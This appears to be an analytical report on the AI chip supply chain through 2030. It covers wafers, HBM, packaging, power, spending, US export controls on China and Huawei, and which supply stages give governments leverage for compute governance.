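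**N3 wafers.** TSMC doesn't publish its N3 output. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's unstoppable AI chip demand has TSMC boosting 3nm production* reports a plan to raise output from 100,000–110,000 wafers a month to 160,000. The starting figure is plausible because Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, the largest part of the roughly 40% not going to AI. If output averages 130,000 to 160,000 wafers a month in 2027 and AI gets 86% of them, AI will have 1.34 to 1.65 million wafers that year.

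Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt may be too high. At the 20 Rubin GPUs per wafer estimated earlier, the 350,000 GPUs in a gigawatt need only 17,500 wafers. Even if the supporting chips need another 17,500, the total is 35,000. The table uses both 55,000 and 35,000.

**Memory.** This calculation is in bits because most public estimates of DRAM demand are. If HBM shipments grow by 50–60% from 2026, as TrendForce expects, they will reach 52 to 55 billion gigabits. A gigawatt of Rubin GPUs needs 0.81 billion gigabits of HBM, plus a great deal of ordinary DRAM for its CPUs. Together, these take up 0.8 to 0.9% of the world's likely DRAM capacity in 2027, allowing for HBM's greater use of wafers per bit. The table assumes that AI systems can get 30 to 40% of that capacity.

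**Packaging and power.** CoWoS capacity should average about 165,000 wafers a month if it grows from 130,000 to 200,000 during the year. At 11 accelerators per wafer, a gigawatt needs about 32,000 wafers. For powered sites, the range is the earlier one of 50% to 100% annual growth.

| Stage | Available to AI in 2027 | Needed per gigawatt | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers, Patel's figure | 1.34–1.65 million | 55,000 | 24–30 |
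| N3 wafers, lower figure | 1.34–1.65 million | 35,000 | 38–47 |
| HBM and server DRAM | 30–40% of DRAM capacity | 0.8–0.9% | 33–50 |
| CoWoS | 1.6–1.8 million wafers | 32,000 | 50–56 |
| HBM alone | 52–55 billion gigabits | 0.81 billion | 64–69 |
| Powered sites | – | – | 22–60 |

On these figures, N3 wafers are the most likely limit in 2027, with memory close behind. Their order depends on the number of wafers needed per gigawatt, the least certain input. Packaging looks less tight, although larger packages or more CPUs on the same lines would lower its figure. Patel's gigawatt covers only the power that servers draw, and he estimates that a whole site needs 20 to 30% more. The table leaves out that difference because the other uncertainties are larger.

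HBM supply may be enough for more than 60 gigawatts of Rubin systems, but the memory for their CPUs would push AI's share of DRAM capacity above half unless NVIDIA cut the amount per CPU again.

These sums are rough, and other estimates differ widely from them. Analysts cited by the IEA thought HBM could support at most about 25 gigawatts of servers a year through 2027, less than half the figure these sums give for HBM alone. Chips from Google and Amazon use less power than Rubin per gigabyte of HBM, but that explains only part of the gap. DIGITIMES has a higher forecast, with 26 million accelerators shipping in 2027. At SemiAnalysis's ratios, the N3 wafers used for AI would make only 9 to 11 million Rubin GPUs, or 18 to 23 million of Google's smaller TPU v7 chips. Some accelerators will use other processes, but probably not enough to make up the difference, so either DIGITIMES is too optimistic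 or SemiAnalysis is allowing too many wafers per chip.

If TSMC published its output by process and the memory companies published their HBM shipments in bits, that would settle some of this. Epoch AI's component estimates end in the last quarter of 2025, before the main move to N3, and leave out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft and Huawei.

### What divides the forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters who compared the stages in 2026 disagreed widely about which would limit supply. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 wafers to be the main limit, followed by memory. Patel agreed that chips were the limit. He thought the underlying shortage was of cleanroom space in 2026 and 2027, and expected it to be of EUV machines by 2028 or 2029. Elon Musk expected electricity to run short as early as 2026. Energy is also the main limit in a teaching model from a Stanford course, because its supply grows by 15%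 a year in the model, compared with 28% for memory bandwidth, 35% for interconnect and 45% for chip production.

The Stanford model compares growth rates, which can be misleading when AI uses very different shares of each supply. Patel says data centres use only 3 to 4% of US grid power. If total supply grew by 3% a year and data centres took all the growth, their power use would almost double in the first year. Other uses don't take a similarly large share of CoWoS capacity. Slow growth in electricity therefore limits AI less than equally slow growth in packaging would, as long as data centres can connect to the supply.

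The main disagreement about power is whether they can. Patel expects that near the end of the decade, about half of the data-centre capacity added each year will use its own generators. He counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment with hundreds of gigawatts of data-centre orders, and says developers can also use ship engines, fuel cells and solar panels with batteries.

The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030. If the industry is adding 100 gigawatts a year by then, Patel's forecast implies about 50 gigawatts of new self-powered sites in a single year, roughly two to three times the IEA's total. Patel also counts power sources other than gas, but they can't easily explain such a large gap.

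The number of construction workers needed is another reason to doubt that money alone can solve the power problem. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" but expects factories in Asia to supply larger prebuilt sections, so that sites need fewer electricians and plumbers.

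Patel's forecast for EUV machines gives an upper limit on the supply of AI chips in 2030. He expects chipmakers to have about 700 machines by then, and estimates that 3.5 machines can make a gigawatt of AI chips a year. All 700 could make 200 gigawatts a year, but he says they won't all be used for AI. If half were used to make chips for phones, PCs and other products, the limit would be 100 gigawatts. Faster machines would raise the limit, but Patel leaves those improvements out for simplicity.

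His estimate also assumes that suppliers won't believe in AI demand soon enough to expand. He describes AI companies asking for a certain amount, NVIDIA preparing for slightly less, and suppliers further up the chain preparing for perhaps half. This fits TSMC's record since 2023. But suppliers have since raised their plans, and ASML could do the same for 2029 and 2030. It is less clear whether ASML's own suppliers could keep up, because each machine needs about 18 very precise mirrors that only a small specialised workforce can make.

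### Growth in computing power

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. Any slowdown may only be a lull before NVIDIA's Rubin chips arrive, since the company hadn't reported any sales of them by the end of July 2026.

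Sales from one quarter can be a poor guide to the trend. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total computing power of the Google TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful chips.

The 2.5-fold trend can be compared with the supply estimates by allowing for improvements in the chips. If each watt does 30 to 40% more work every year, power for new accelerators has to grow 1.8- to 1.9-fold a year to keep up the trend. Starting from 25 to 30 gigawatts in 2026, the industry would have to supply these amounts:

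| Year | New accelerators needed to stay on trend (gigawatts) |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 45–58 |
| 2028 | 80–111 |
| 2030 | 254–410 |

The trend is barely possible in 2027 if the lower wafer requirement is right. Under Patel's limit, it isn't possible in 2030 even if every EUV machine is used for AI chips. Growth would continue at the limit, but more slowly. At 200 gigawatts in 2030, the computing power sold would have grown about 2.2-fold a year since 2026, and at 100 gigawatts about 1.9-fold.

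AI companies can also get more out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A shortage of parts therefore limits useful AI work less than it limits the number of chips.

### Money as a rival limit

All these estimates assume that somebody will pay for the accelerators. At $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt, adding 50 gigawatts worldwide in a year would cost $2 to $2.5 trillion. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the large cloud companies' capital spending was $416 billion in 2025. Analysts expect it to be $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year from then until 2030.

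Five cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they keep that share and put all their forecast spending into AI data centres, the forecast implies 31 to 39 gigawatts of new accelerators worldwide in 2027, and 34 to 42 in 2028 and 2030. These estimates are probably somewhat high, because the companies also buy other things and some of each year's money pays for sites that open later. The estimates are well below the trend in computing power and close to what the supply chain can make in 2027.

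However, analysts' spending forecasts have been too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that the consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Forecasts for 2028 to 2030 may be flat mostly because few analysts want to predict another large rise so far ahead.

Spending can't keep rising at its recent pace without outside funding. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. If those trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. Oracle has already passed that point, and Microsoft would reach it in 2028. The Next Web reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026.

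Crossing that line doesn't force the companies to stop. They remain profitable, and FactSet (2026) describes them turning to debt, share sales and large leases. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds.

How much they would need depends on how fast capital spending grows. Suppose their cash flow is roughly Vanguard's figure of $777 billion in 2026 and then grows by 23% a year. If capital spending follows the analysts' forecast, the shortfall is about $145 billion in 2027 and almost disappears in 2028. If it instead keeps growing by 70% a year, the shortfall is about $365 billion in 2027 and more than $1 trillion in 2028. Investors might fund the 2027 shortfall, but they would need far more confidence in AI revenue to fund the one in 2028.

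That revenue comes largely from AI companies that rent the chips. Patel estimates that renting a gigawatt costs roughly $10 to $13 billion a year, so 30 gigawatts of new accelerators need $300 to $390 billion of extra spending every year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, one of the largest customers, was spending on computing at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, enough to rent 3 to 4 gigawatts. Its spending has been quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's has been tripling. Another year of quadrupling would let Anthropic alone rent another 9 to 12 gigawatts. If its growth halved, cloud companies would have to find many other customers for the chips they had ordered.

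No component would limit supply if demand slowed enough. If the cloud companies hold their spending at the 2026 level, the world could buy only about 22 to 27 gigawatts of accelerators in 2027, less than almost every stage could support. Suppliers would have unsold capacity, and the memory glut that some analysts expect in 2028 could begin early.

### What would limit supply in 2027, 2028 and 2030

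In **2027**, parts are more likely than money to limit supply. Most of the factories that will supply that year already exist, and in November 2026 Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* still described demand as exceeding supply. If a gigawatt needs close to 55,000 N3 wafers, those wafers are the most likely single limit. If it needs 35,000, wafers and memory are about equally scarce, and spending in line with the analysts' forecast would buy only about as much as the factories could make.

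What limits supply in **2028** depends mainly on spending. If spending grows by 70% a year again, buyers will want 63 to 79 gigawatts. New N3 fabs and DRAM factories will be open but not yet at full output, so wafers and memory will stay short, and power probably will too. If spending stays near $1.2 trillion, those factories could meet the demand for 34 to 42 gigawatts, and there may be no industry-wide shortage of parts, though some buyers could still lack powered buildings.

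EUV machines could become the limit in 2030 if AI buyers want around 100 gigawatts a year and other industries keep half the machines. Buying that much would cost $4 to $5 trillion a year at today's prices, more than twice the worldwide spending implied by the analysts' forecast. At that level of demand, electricity would run short first if the IEA is right about on-site generation, while EUV machines would run short first if Patel is right. At half that level, neither would necessarily limit supply, and a shortage would more likely come from a factory delayed or cancelled in 2027 or 2028.

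## Export controls on China as a test of controlling a scarce component

The part that limits accelerator production in China can differ from the one that limits it elsewhere, because US export controls keep Chinese companies from buying many parts. At the end of 2024, the world was short of packaging, but China has large packaging firms of its own, and its accelerator makers were about to lose their supply of memory. A shortage of EUV machines might limit world output around 2030, but Chinese chipmakers already have to work without them.

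The controls are also a rare chance to see what happens to output when a government restricts a scarce part.

### The rules from 2022 to late 2026

In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, revised the performance limits for chips and required licences for exports to more countries. The bureau tightened the rules on tools the same day.

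Chinese companies could still buy HBM until December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then required a licence to send it to China. The rule applies to Korean memory because the United States claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology. The rule also restricts tools that etch the deep holes needed for HBM.

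In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy on finished chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to sell NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where they previously presumed denial.

The newest rule aims to stop Chinese companies getting round the controls by remotely using American chips in other countries' data centres, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller has needed a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries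 under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 of NVIDIA's H100s, or three racks of its B300s. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American customers there.

The bureau filed this rule the day before NVIDIA reported its November results. The next day, NVIDIA's board announced a new committee to oversee national security and export controls, according to *英伟达财报电话会* (刘蕊, 2026).

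### A month to stockpile

The HBM rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but sellers didn't have to comply until 31 December. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China that month, for about $1.4 billion. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure and puts China's total purchases from all suppliers at 13 million stacks.

The main user was Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, whose 910C accelerator uses eight stacks. If 80% of packages survive assembly, as Epoch assumes, 7 million stacks are enough for 700,000 accelerators, nearly as many as the 800,000 Huawei made in 2025. The four-week delay therefore gave Chinese companies most of a year's supply. Immediate enforcement wouldn't have prevented all the stockpiling, because press reports and officials had signalled the restrictions for months.

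### What happened to Huawei's output

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. They expected Chinese factories to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million chips if it had unlimited memory.

Huawei is now on course to make far more accelerators than forecast. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million in 2026, using memory from several sources.

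| Accelerator | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably similar to that in phones | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The forecast for Chinese HBM was roughly right, although each 950DT in Epoch's estimate has a quarter less memory than a 910C. Patel and his co-authors were further off about the stockpile, which lasted longer than they expected, and about Huawei, which designed an accelerator that doesn't need HBM. They had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models.

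Because of that substitution, the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C, so Huawei designed it mainly for reading prompts, where arithmetic matters more than bandwidth. Counting accelerators therefore understates the effect of the controls. Epoch expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4% of NVIDIA's.

The supply of Chinese HBM is uncertain. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimates enough for about 600,000 accelerators in 2026. But Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites a Korean report that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was still testing its HBM3 and was unlikely to mass-produce it that year. If CXMT and its smaller rivals supplied none, Epoch's estimate for Huawei would fall only to 1.26 million, because most of Huawei's accelerators use other memory.

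It is harder to say what Huawei would have made without the HBM rule. Five million 910Cs would need 640 million gigabytes of HBM, about 15% of the world's demand in 2026. Huawei would have had to outbid NVIDIA and Google for much of it during a severe shortage, so 5 million is closer to an upper limit than a likely outcome. Even so, Huawei would hardly have given half its accelerators slower memory if it could have bought enough HBM.

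### Memory or logic yield

Huawei's logic chips come increasingly from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Huawei earlier relied on a stock of 2.9 million dies made by TSMC and obtained in violation of the export controls. Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out by mid-2026.

Huawei has responded to SMIC's poor yields by using smaller dies. The Ascend 910C uses two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. Epoch gives an example in which 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip work. With the same density of defects, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, compared with 35% of the 950's.

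Even at a 35% yield, a wafer would provide roughly 50 good dies. The 1.07 million 950s in the table would then need about 4,500 wafers a month, allowing for packaging losses. That is 7 or 8% of the 60,000 advanced-process wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to be able to make in 2026. SMIC also has to supply phone makers and other AI chip designers, but this estimate could be much too low and logic would still not be the limit.

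China's negotiating position also suggests that memory is the tighter constraint. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its HBM controls during trade talks, but didn't ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools.

Memory probably limits how many accelerators Huawei can make now, while SMIC's technology limits how well each one performs. Epoch expects the limit on performance to tighten. It compares NVIDIA's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM.

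| NVIDIA's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

By 2028, China's disadvantages in memory and logic would be about equally large. CXMT would be using 100,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. Without EUV machines, SMIC would still be making chips with about half the transistor density of TSMC's best. Huawei could put more processing power beside each gigabyte of memory, but that would take more of SMIC's wafers and might make logic a limit on production too.

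### Whether a chip for China displaces one for someone else

Selling finished accelerators to China can leave fewer for other buyers, because companies such as NVIDIA make them from the same scarce parts as the accelerators they sell elsewhere. If HBM limits world output and its supply is fixed for the year, making 100,000 H200s for China uses 14.1 million gigabytes of HBM that could otherwise go into about 49,000 B300s for other buyers.

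The January 2026 rule turns this reallocation argument into licence conditions. An exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay its US customers' orders for advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the amount shipped to US customers.

These conditions protect the supply of wafers better than that of memory. The bureau's summary mentions foundry capacity but not HBM, and the condition on delays covers only the exporter's own customers. If NVIDIA bought HBM for Chinese orders that AMD would otherwise have bought, NVIDIA could still meet that condition while AMD's customers waited. The 50% cap doesn't prevent this. If US customers had bought a million H200s (an illustrative figure), NVIDIA could send China 500,000, which would contain as much HBM as about 245,000 B300s.

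However, a chip for China displaces another only if it uses a part that is limiting production of the other chip. There are several cases where it doesn't:

- **Older parts.** The stacks Samsung rushed to China in 2024 were mostly HBM2E, which NVIDIA's newest accelerators couldn't use. Samsung could have used the DRAM wafers for something else, but selling the finished stacks took nothing from NVIDIA.
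- **Spare packaging lines.** When NVIDIA had Amkor package H200s for China, those chips didn't take space on TSMC's crowded lines. They still needed HBM and processor wafers.
- **A different process.** If N3 wafers were the only shortage, H200s would not reduce production of Rubin GPUs, because they use an older process. This exception is weakening as TSMC converts older production lines to N3.

Finished chips can be scarce even when their parts are obsolete. According to 刘蕊, NVIDIA said in November 2026 that customers were renewing multi-year Hopper rentals at up to twice the original price. An H200 already in a warehouse would therefore be valuable to an American customer with space and power for it, even if making another would not displace a newer chip.

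Over several years, the argument also depends on whether Chinese orders help pay for new memory factories, which would eventually increase supply for everyone. But new factories take years to open, so orders placed during a shortage mostly redistribute existing supply.

### Faster Chinese production

Critics argue, with some justification, that the controls encourage China to replace the parts it can't buy. Without the HBM rule, Huawei would probably prefer Samsung's proven stacks to CXMT's first attempts, so the rule gives CXMT a guaranteed customer. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) says government policy and AI demand are speeding up Chinese work on HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reports that three Chinese companies are developing tools to assemble the stacks.

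But China had been trying to build a self-sufficient chip industry for decades before the controls, so they can't have caused all of this progress. Chinese production also starts from a low level. In Epoch's optimistic case, China uses 18 times as many wafers for HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei's output would then equal 12 to 18 million H100s a year, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from NVIDIA in 2028. On those figures, faster Chinese production is a weak objection before 2030 and a more serious one afterwards.

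Gaps in the tool controls strengthen the objection. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and can still buy advanced equipment from Japanese suppliers for making HBM's vertical connections. The controls therefore restrict HBM itself more tightly than the tools used to make it.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Estimates of HBM smuggling are very rough. Epoch calls its own estimate speculative and bases it on unexplained rises in revenue at two distributors that allegedly sent HBM to China. Still, HBM is so expensive that it would be difficult to smuggle enough to be decisive. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese factories, it would have to pay more than $40 billion. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output would still reach only about 11% of NVIDIA's.

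Remote access is a larger weakness, because a Chinese company that rents NVIDIA chips abroad doesn't need Huawei to make any. Patel and colleagues say that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained its Seed models in the United States on a US company's cloud. In May guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that exporters still needed licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever those companies were located. The guidance did not settle the rules for Chinese companies renting chips that someone else owned, which the November rule now addresses.

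The rule may be hard to enforce. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of 50 data centres, for a total of 35,000, and no site would exceed the threshold if it had no other such customers. The rule counts linked data centres together, so the provider would have to keep the sites unconnected. The chips would then be useful for answering users' questions but much less so for training one large model.

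Chips can also be shipped on to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between NVIDIA and the Chinese company Megaspeed may have gone there. Patel and colleagues note that renting has one advantage over selling, which is that a government can later cut off access to a rented chip.

### Costs for allied suppliers

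Samsung had the most to lose from the HBM rule. It had sold 11.4 million stacks to China, and it couldn't easily replace those sales until its HBM3E qualified with a major new customer in September 2025, nine months after the rule. The global shortage then solved much of the problem, because US designers were buying nearly all the HBM available.

For chipmaking tools, the costs can fall on American companies instead. Japan and the Netherlands have their own controls, which Patel and colleagues say often follow US ones by six months or don't follow at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies place rush orders with Japanese toolmakers while American toolmakers can't sell to them. The delay also gives China time to stockpile, as Samsung's shipments let it do in December 2024.

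The cost of the controls to Korean memory makers depends on how long the shortage lasts. While HBM is sold out, Samsung can sell the stacks it can't sell to Huawei to other buyers at a good price. If memory becomes plentiful in 2028, as some analysts expect, lost Chinese orders could leave production lines idle, and South Korea would have a stronger reason to oppose the controls.

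## Which supply stage gives governments the most leverage

A government has leverage over AI hardware when it can track the growth of AI computing power, slow it or direct who gets it. Besides scarcity, a supply stage offers more leverage when few companies make the product, buyers have no ready substitute, a rival source would take years to build, the product is easy to count, AI uses most of it, and its makers are in countries that cooperate. US controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), for example, depend heavily on South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of it.

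### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which sums the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

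Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to the whole AI supply chain. HBM scores 4,174, based on company shares of about 57, 22 and 21%. This is as concentrated as a market split equally among 2.4 companies. For wafers and accelerators, Akimitsu gives only the leading company's share, so the table shows the square of that share, which is the lowest the index could be.

| Stage | HHI | Nearest substitute | Time to build another source | AI's share of use | Main makers |
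|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 4,174 | Slower memory | More than 3 years | Over 90% | South Korea, US |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | EMIB; outside packagers | Months in a finished building; years for a new plant | Over 90% | Taiwan |
| Leading-edge wafers | At least 8,464, by country | Samsung or Intel, after a redesign | 3–5 years | Just under 60% of N3 in 2026 | Taiwan |
| EUV machines | About 10,000 | Older machines, with more defects | No rival in sight | Shared with phones and PCs | Netherlands |
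| Finished accelerators | At least 7,396 | Other designers' chips | 3–5 years | All | US designers |
| Data centres | 1,410, for cloud services | Sites elsewhere | 2–3 years or more | Part | Many countries |

Counting by country instead of by company raises the HBM makers' index score to about 6,600, because two of the three are headquartered in Korea. The country figure matters more to a government seeking an agreement, and the company figure to an inspector who has to visit factories.

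A high score also doesn't guarantee lasting leverage. Packaging scores almost twice as high as HBM, but other companies can add packaging lines much faster than they can build memory factories. HBM does well on most of the tests. Three companies make 97% of HBM wafers, and AI Frontiers notes that governments can control HBM separately because its makers produce it apart from the processor. Its main weakness is that chip designers can do without it, as Huawei has with a slower accelerator.

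EUV machines are the easiest product to count, because ASML sells only a few dozen a year. But the same machine can make both phone chips and accelerators. Leading-edge wafers can also carry either kind of chip, so an inspector would need to know which designs were on them.

Accelerators are simple to count at the factory but hard to follow afterwards, so HBM and packaging are the best stages at which to count them. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Dorsey (2026) says of the most advanced chips that "we have no idea where they go". Satellites can spot large data centres but may miss sites below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 NVIDIA H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. Each data centre is still subject to the laws of the country it stands in, so data centres are the best place for governments to influence how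 companies use chips.

### Controls that act now and controls that last

A government that wants to slow production has to consider which stage is limiting output. If packaging lines could handle 20% more accelerators than the HBM supply allows, removing a sixth of packaging capacity would not reduce output. Only a complete halt would reduce output regardless of which essential stage it targeted.

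Suppose HBM limits output today but memory makers expand by 50% a year. The world's EUV machines could support 88 gigawatts of accelerators in year 1, and new deliveries add 16 gigawatts each year. Governments could withhold 10 gigawatts' worth of HBM every year or halve deliveries of new EUV machines, which would affect output from the following year. The table shows the results in gigawatts.

| Year | HBM allows | EUV machines allow | Output with no control | Output with HBM control | Output with EUV control |
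|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 88 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 104 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 | 120 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| 4 | 135 | 136 | 135 | 125 | 112 |
| 5 | 202 | 152 | 152 | 152 | 120 |

The HBM control cuts output by 25% in year 1 and 7% in year 4, then has no effect in year 5, when EUV machines become the limit. A stricter version that took a quarter of all HBM every year would keep its full effect through year 4 but would also have no effect in year 5. The EUV control has no effect for three years, then cuts output by 17% in year 4 and 21% in year 5. Over the five years, it removes 55 gigawatts, compared with 40 for the HBM control.

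The EUV control is also harder to reverse. Memory makers can sell withheld stacks as soon as a government allows it, but ASML would need years to build the missing machines. Governments would also have to act about three years before seeing any effect, and forecasts of AI hardware demand that far ahead have been badly wrong. If demand in the example stalled at 90 gigawatts, halving EUV deliveries would never affect AI.

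The best stage to restrict in order to slow AI therefore changes as the shortage moves from one stage to another. In late 2026, restricting HBM or N3 wafers would have slowed AI fastest. A government more worried about 2030 would have more reason to consider restricting EUV machines.

### Counting chips from component records

Governments can use suppliers' records to calculate the maximum number of accelerators a company could have made, whichever part is scarce. This is possible because every accelerator of a given model contains the same number of memory stacks and logic dies.

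Suppose a designer declares 1 million accelerators with eight HBM stacks each, and 95% of packages survive assembly. It should have used about 8.4 million stacks. If memory makers recorded deliveries of 9.5 million, the difference is enough for about 128,000 undeclared accelerators. The extra stacks might be in a warehouse, which an inspector could check.

Comparing several components makes cheating harder. At the ratios used earlier, hiding 100,000 Rubin GPUs would mean hiding about 800,000 HBM stacks, 5,000 N3 wafers and 9,000 CoWoS wafers. The designer would need false records from TSMC and at least one memory company.

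According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, its data can be used to check estimates of chip sales and to test whether exports of NVIDIA's H200 to China reduce the supply for US customers, as the US licensing rule requires. But public estimates are too rough to verify a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, so a 10% error would be 2 million chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China, leaving about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners.

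Even accurate records can mislead. AI Frontiers reports that several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung's HBM to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. Anyone counting finished packages would have recorded that memory as used. Records of new production also don't show where existing chips are.

### Who has proposed what

Researchers who want an international limit on AI computing power have mostly proposed watching production. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors would have to monitor fewer than 20 chip factories. They think rival states would find it more useful to track chips from production than to watch data centres, which a state could build in secret.

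*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global registry to which chipmakers and their suppliers would report production and sales. Inspectors would compare the reports with factory logs, customs documents and purchases by large cloud companies.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025). It would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and require members to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Inspectors would follow new chips from the manufacture of HBM and logic through testing and packaging to an approved data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

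The draft treaty is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling equipment would require the agreement of every member of an executive council, initially the United States and China. This makes sense because a country that left the treaty could use the equipment to make chips for years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

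Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six track production, but only two cap production and only two control exports of factory equipment. They conclude that as the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls, tracking production stays feasible but finding hidden data centres does not. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) adds the option of shutting particular factories. Other countries could confirm the closures from satellite images and electricity use.

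In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) recommends that governments act before any treaty exists by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to countries unlikely to accept inspections and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These steps would keep a later limit possible without imposing one now.

The US Congress has been considering narrower measures aimed at China. The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips to verify their location and chipmakers to report possible diversion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The Center for AI Safety argues that this would let officials approve more exports without losing track of the chips. In May 2026 the Senate passed a separate bill to reward whistleblowers who report export violations, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

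A third bill, the MATCH Act, targets equipment. It would restrict China's access to immersion DUV machines, the generation before EUV, and to servicing for the machines it already has. Allies would get 150 days to align their own rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the Senate's annual defence bill would include both the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Congress was still negotiating the MATCH Act in late November.

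### Priorities and subsidies

Governments can also influence who gets scarce parts without reducing the total. The US licence conditions for H200 exports give American customers priority, and a government could reserve supply for universities or hospitals. Such rules matter only during a shortage, so they would lose their effect if HBM became plentiful in 2028.

Subsidy conditions work in almost the opposite way. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 bars companies that accept its grants from substantially expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years. A future programme could require recipients to keep auditable production records. But SK Hynix is too profitable now to need public money with unwelcome terms. Governments would have more bargaining power in a slump, and the factories they paid for would open during the next recovery.

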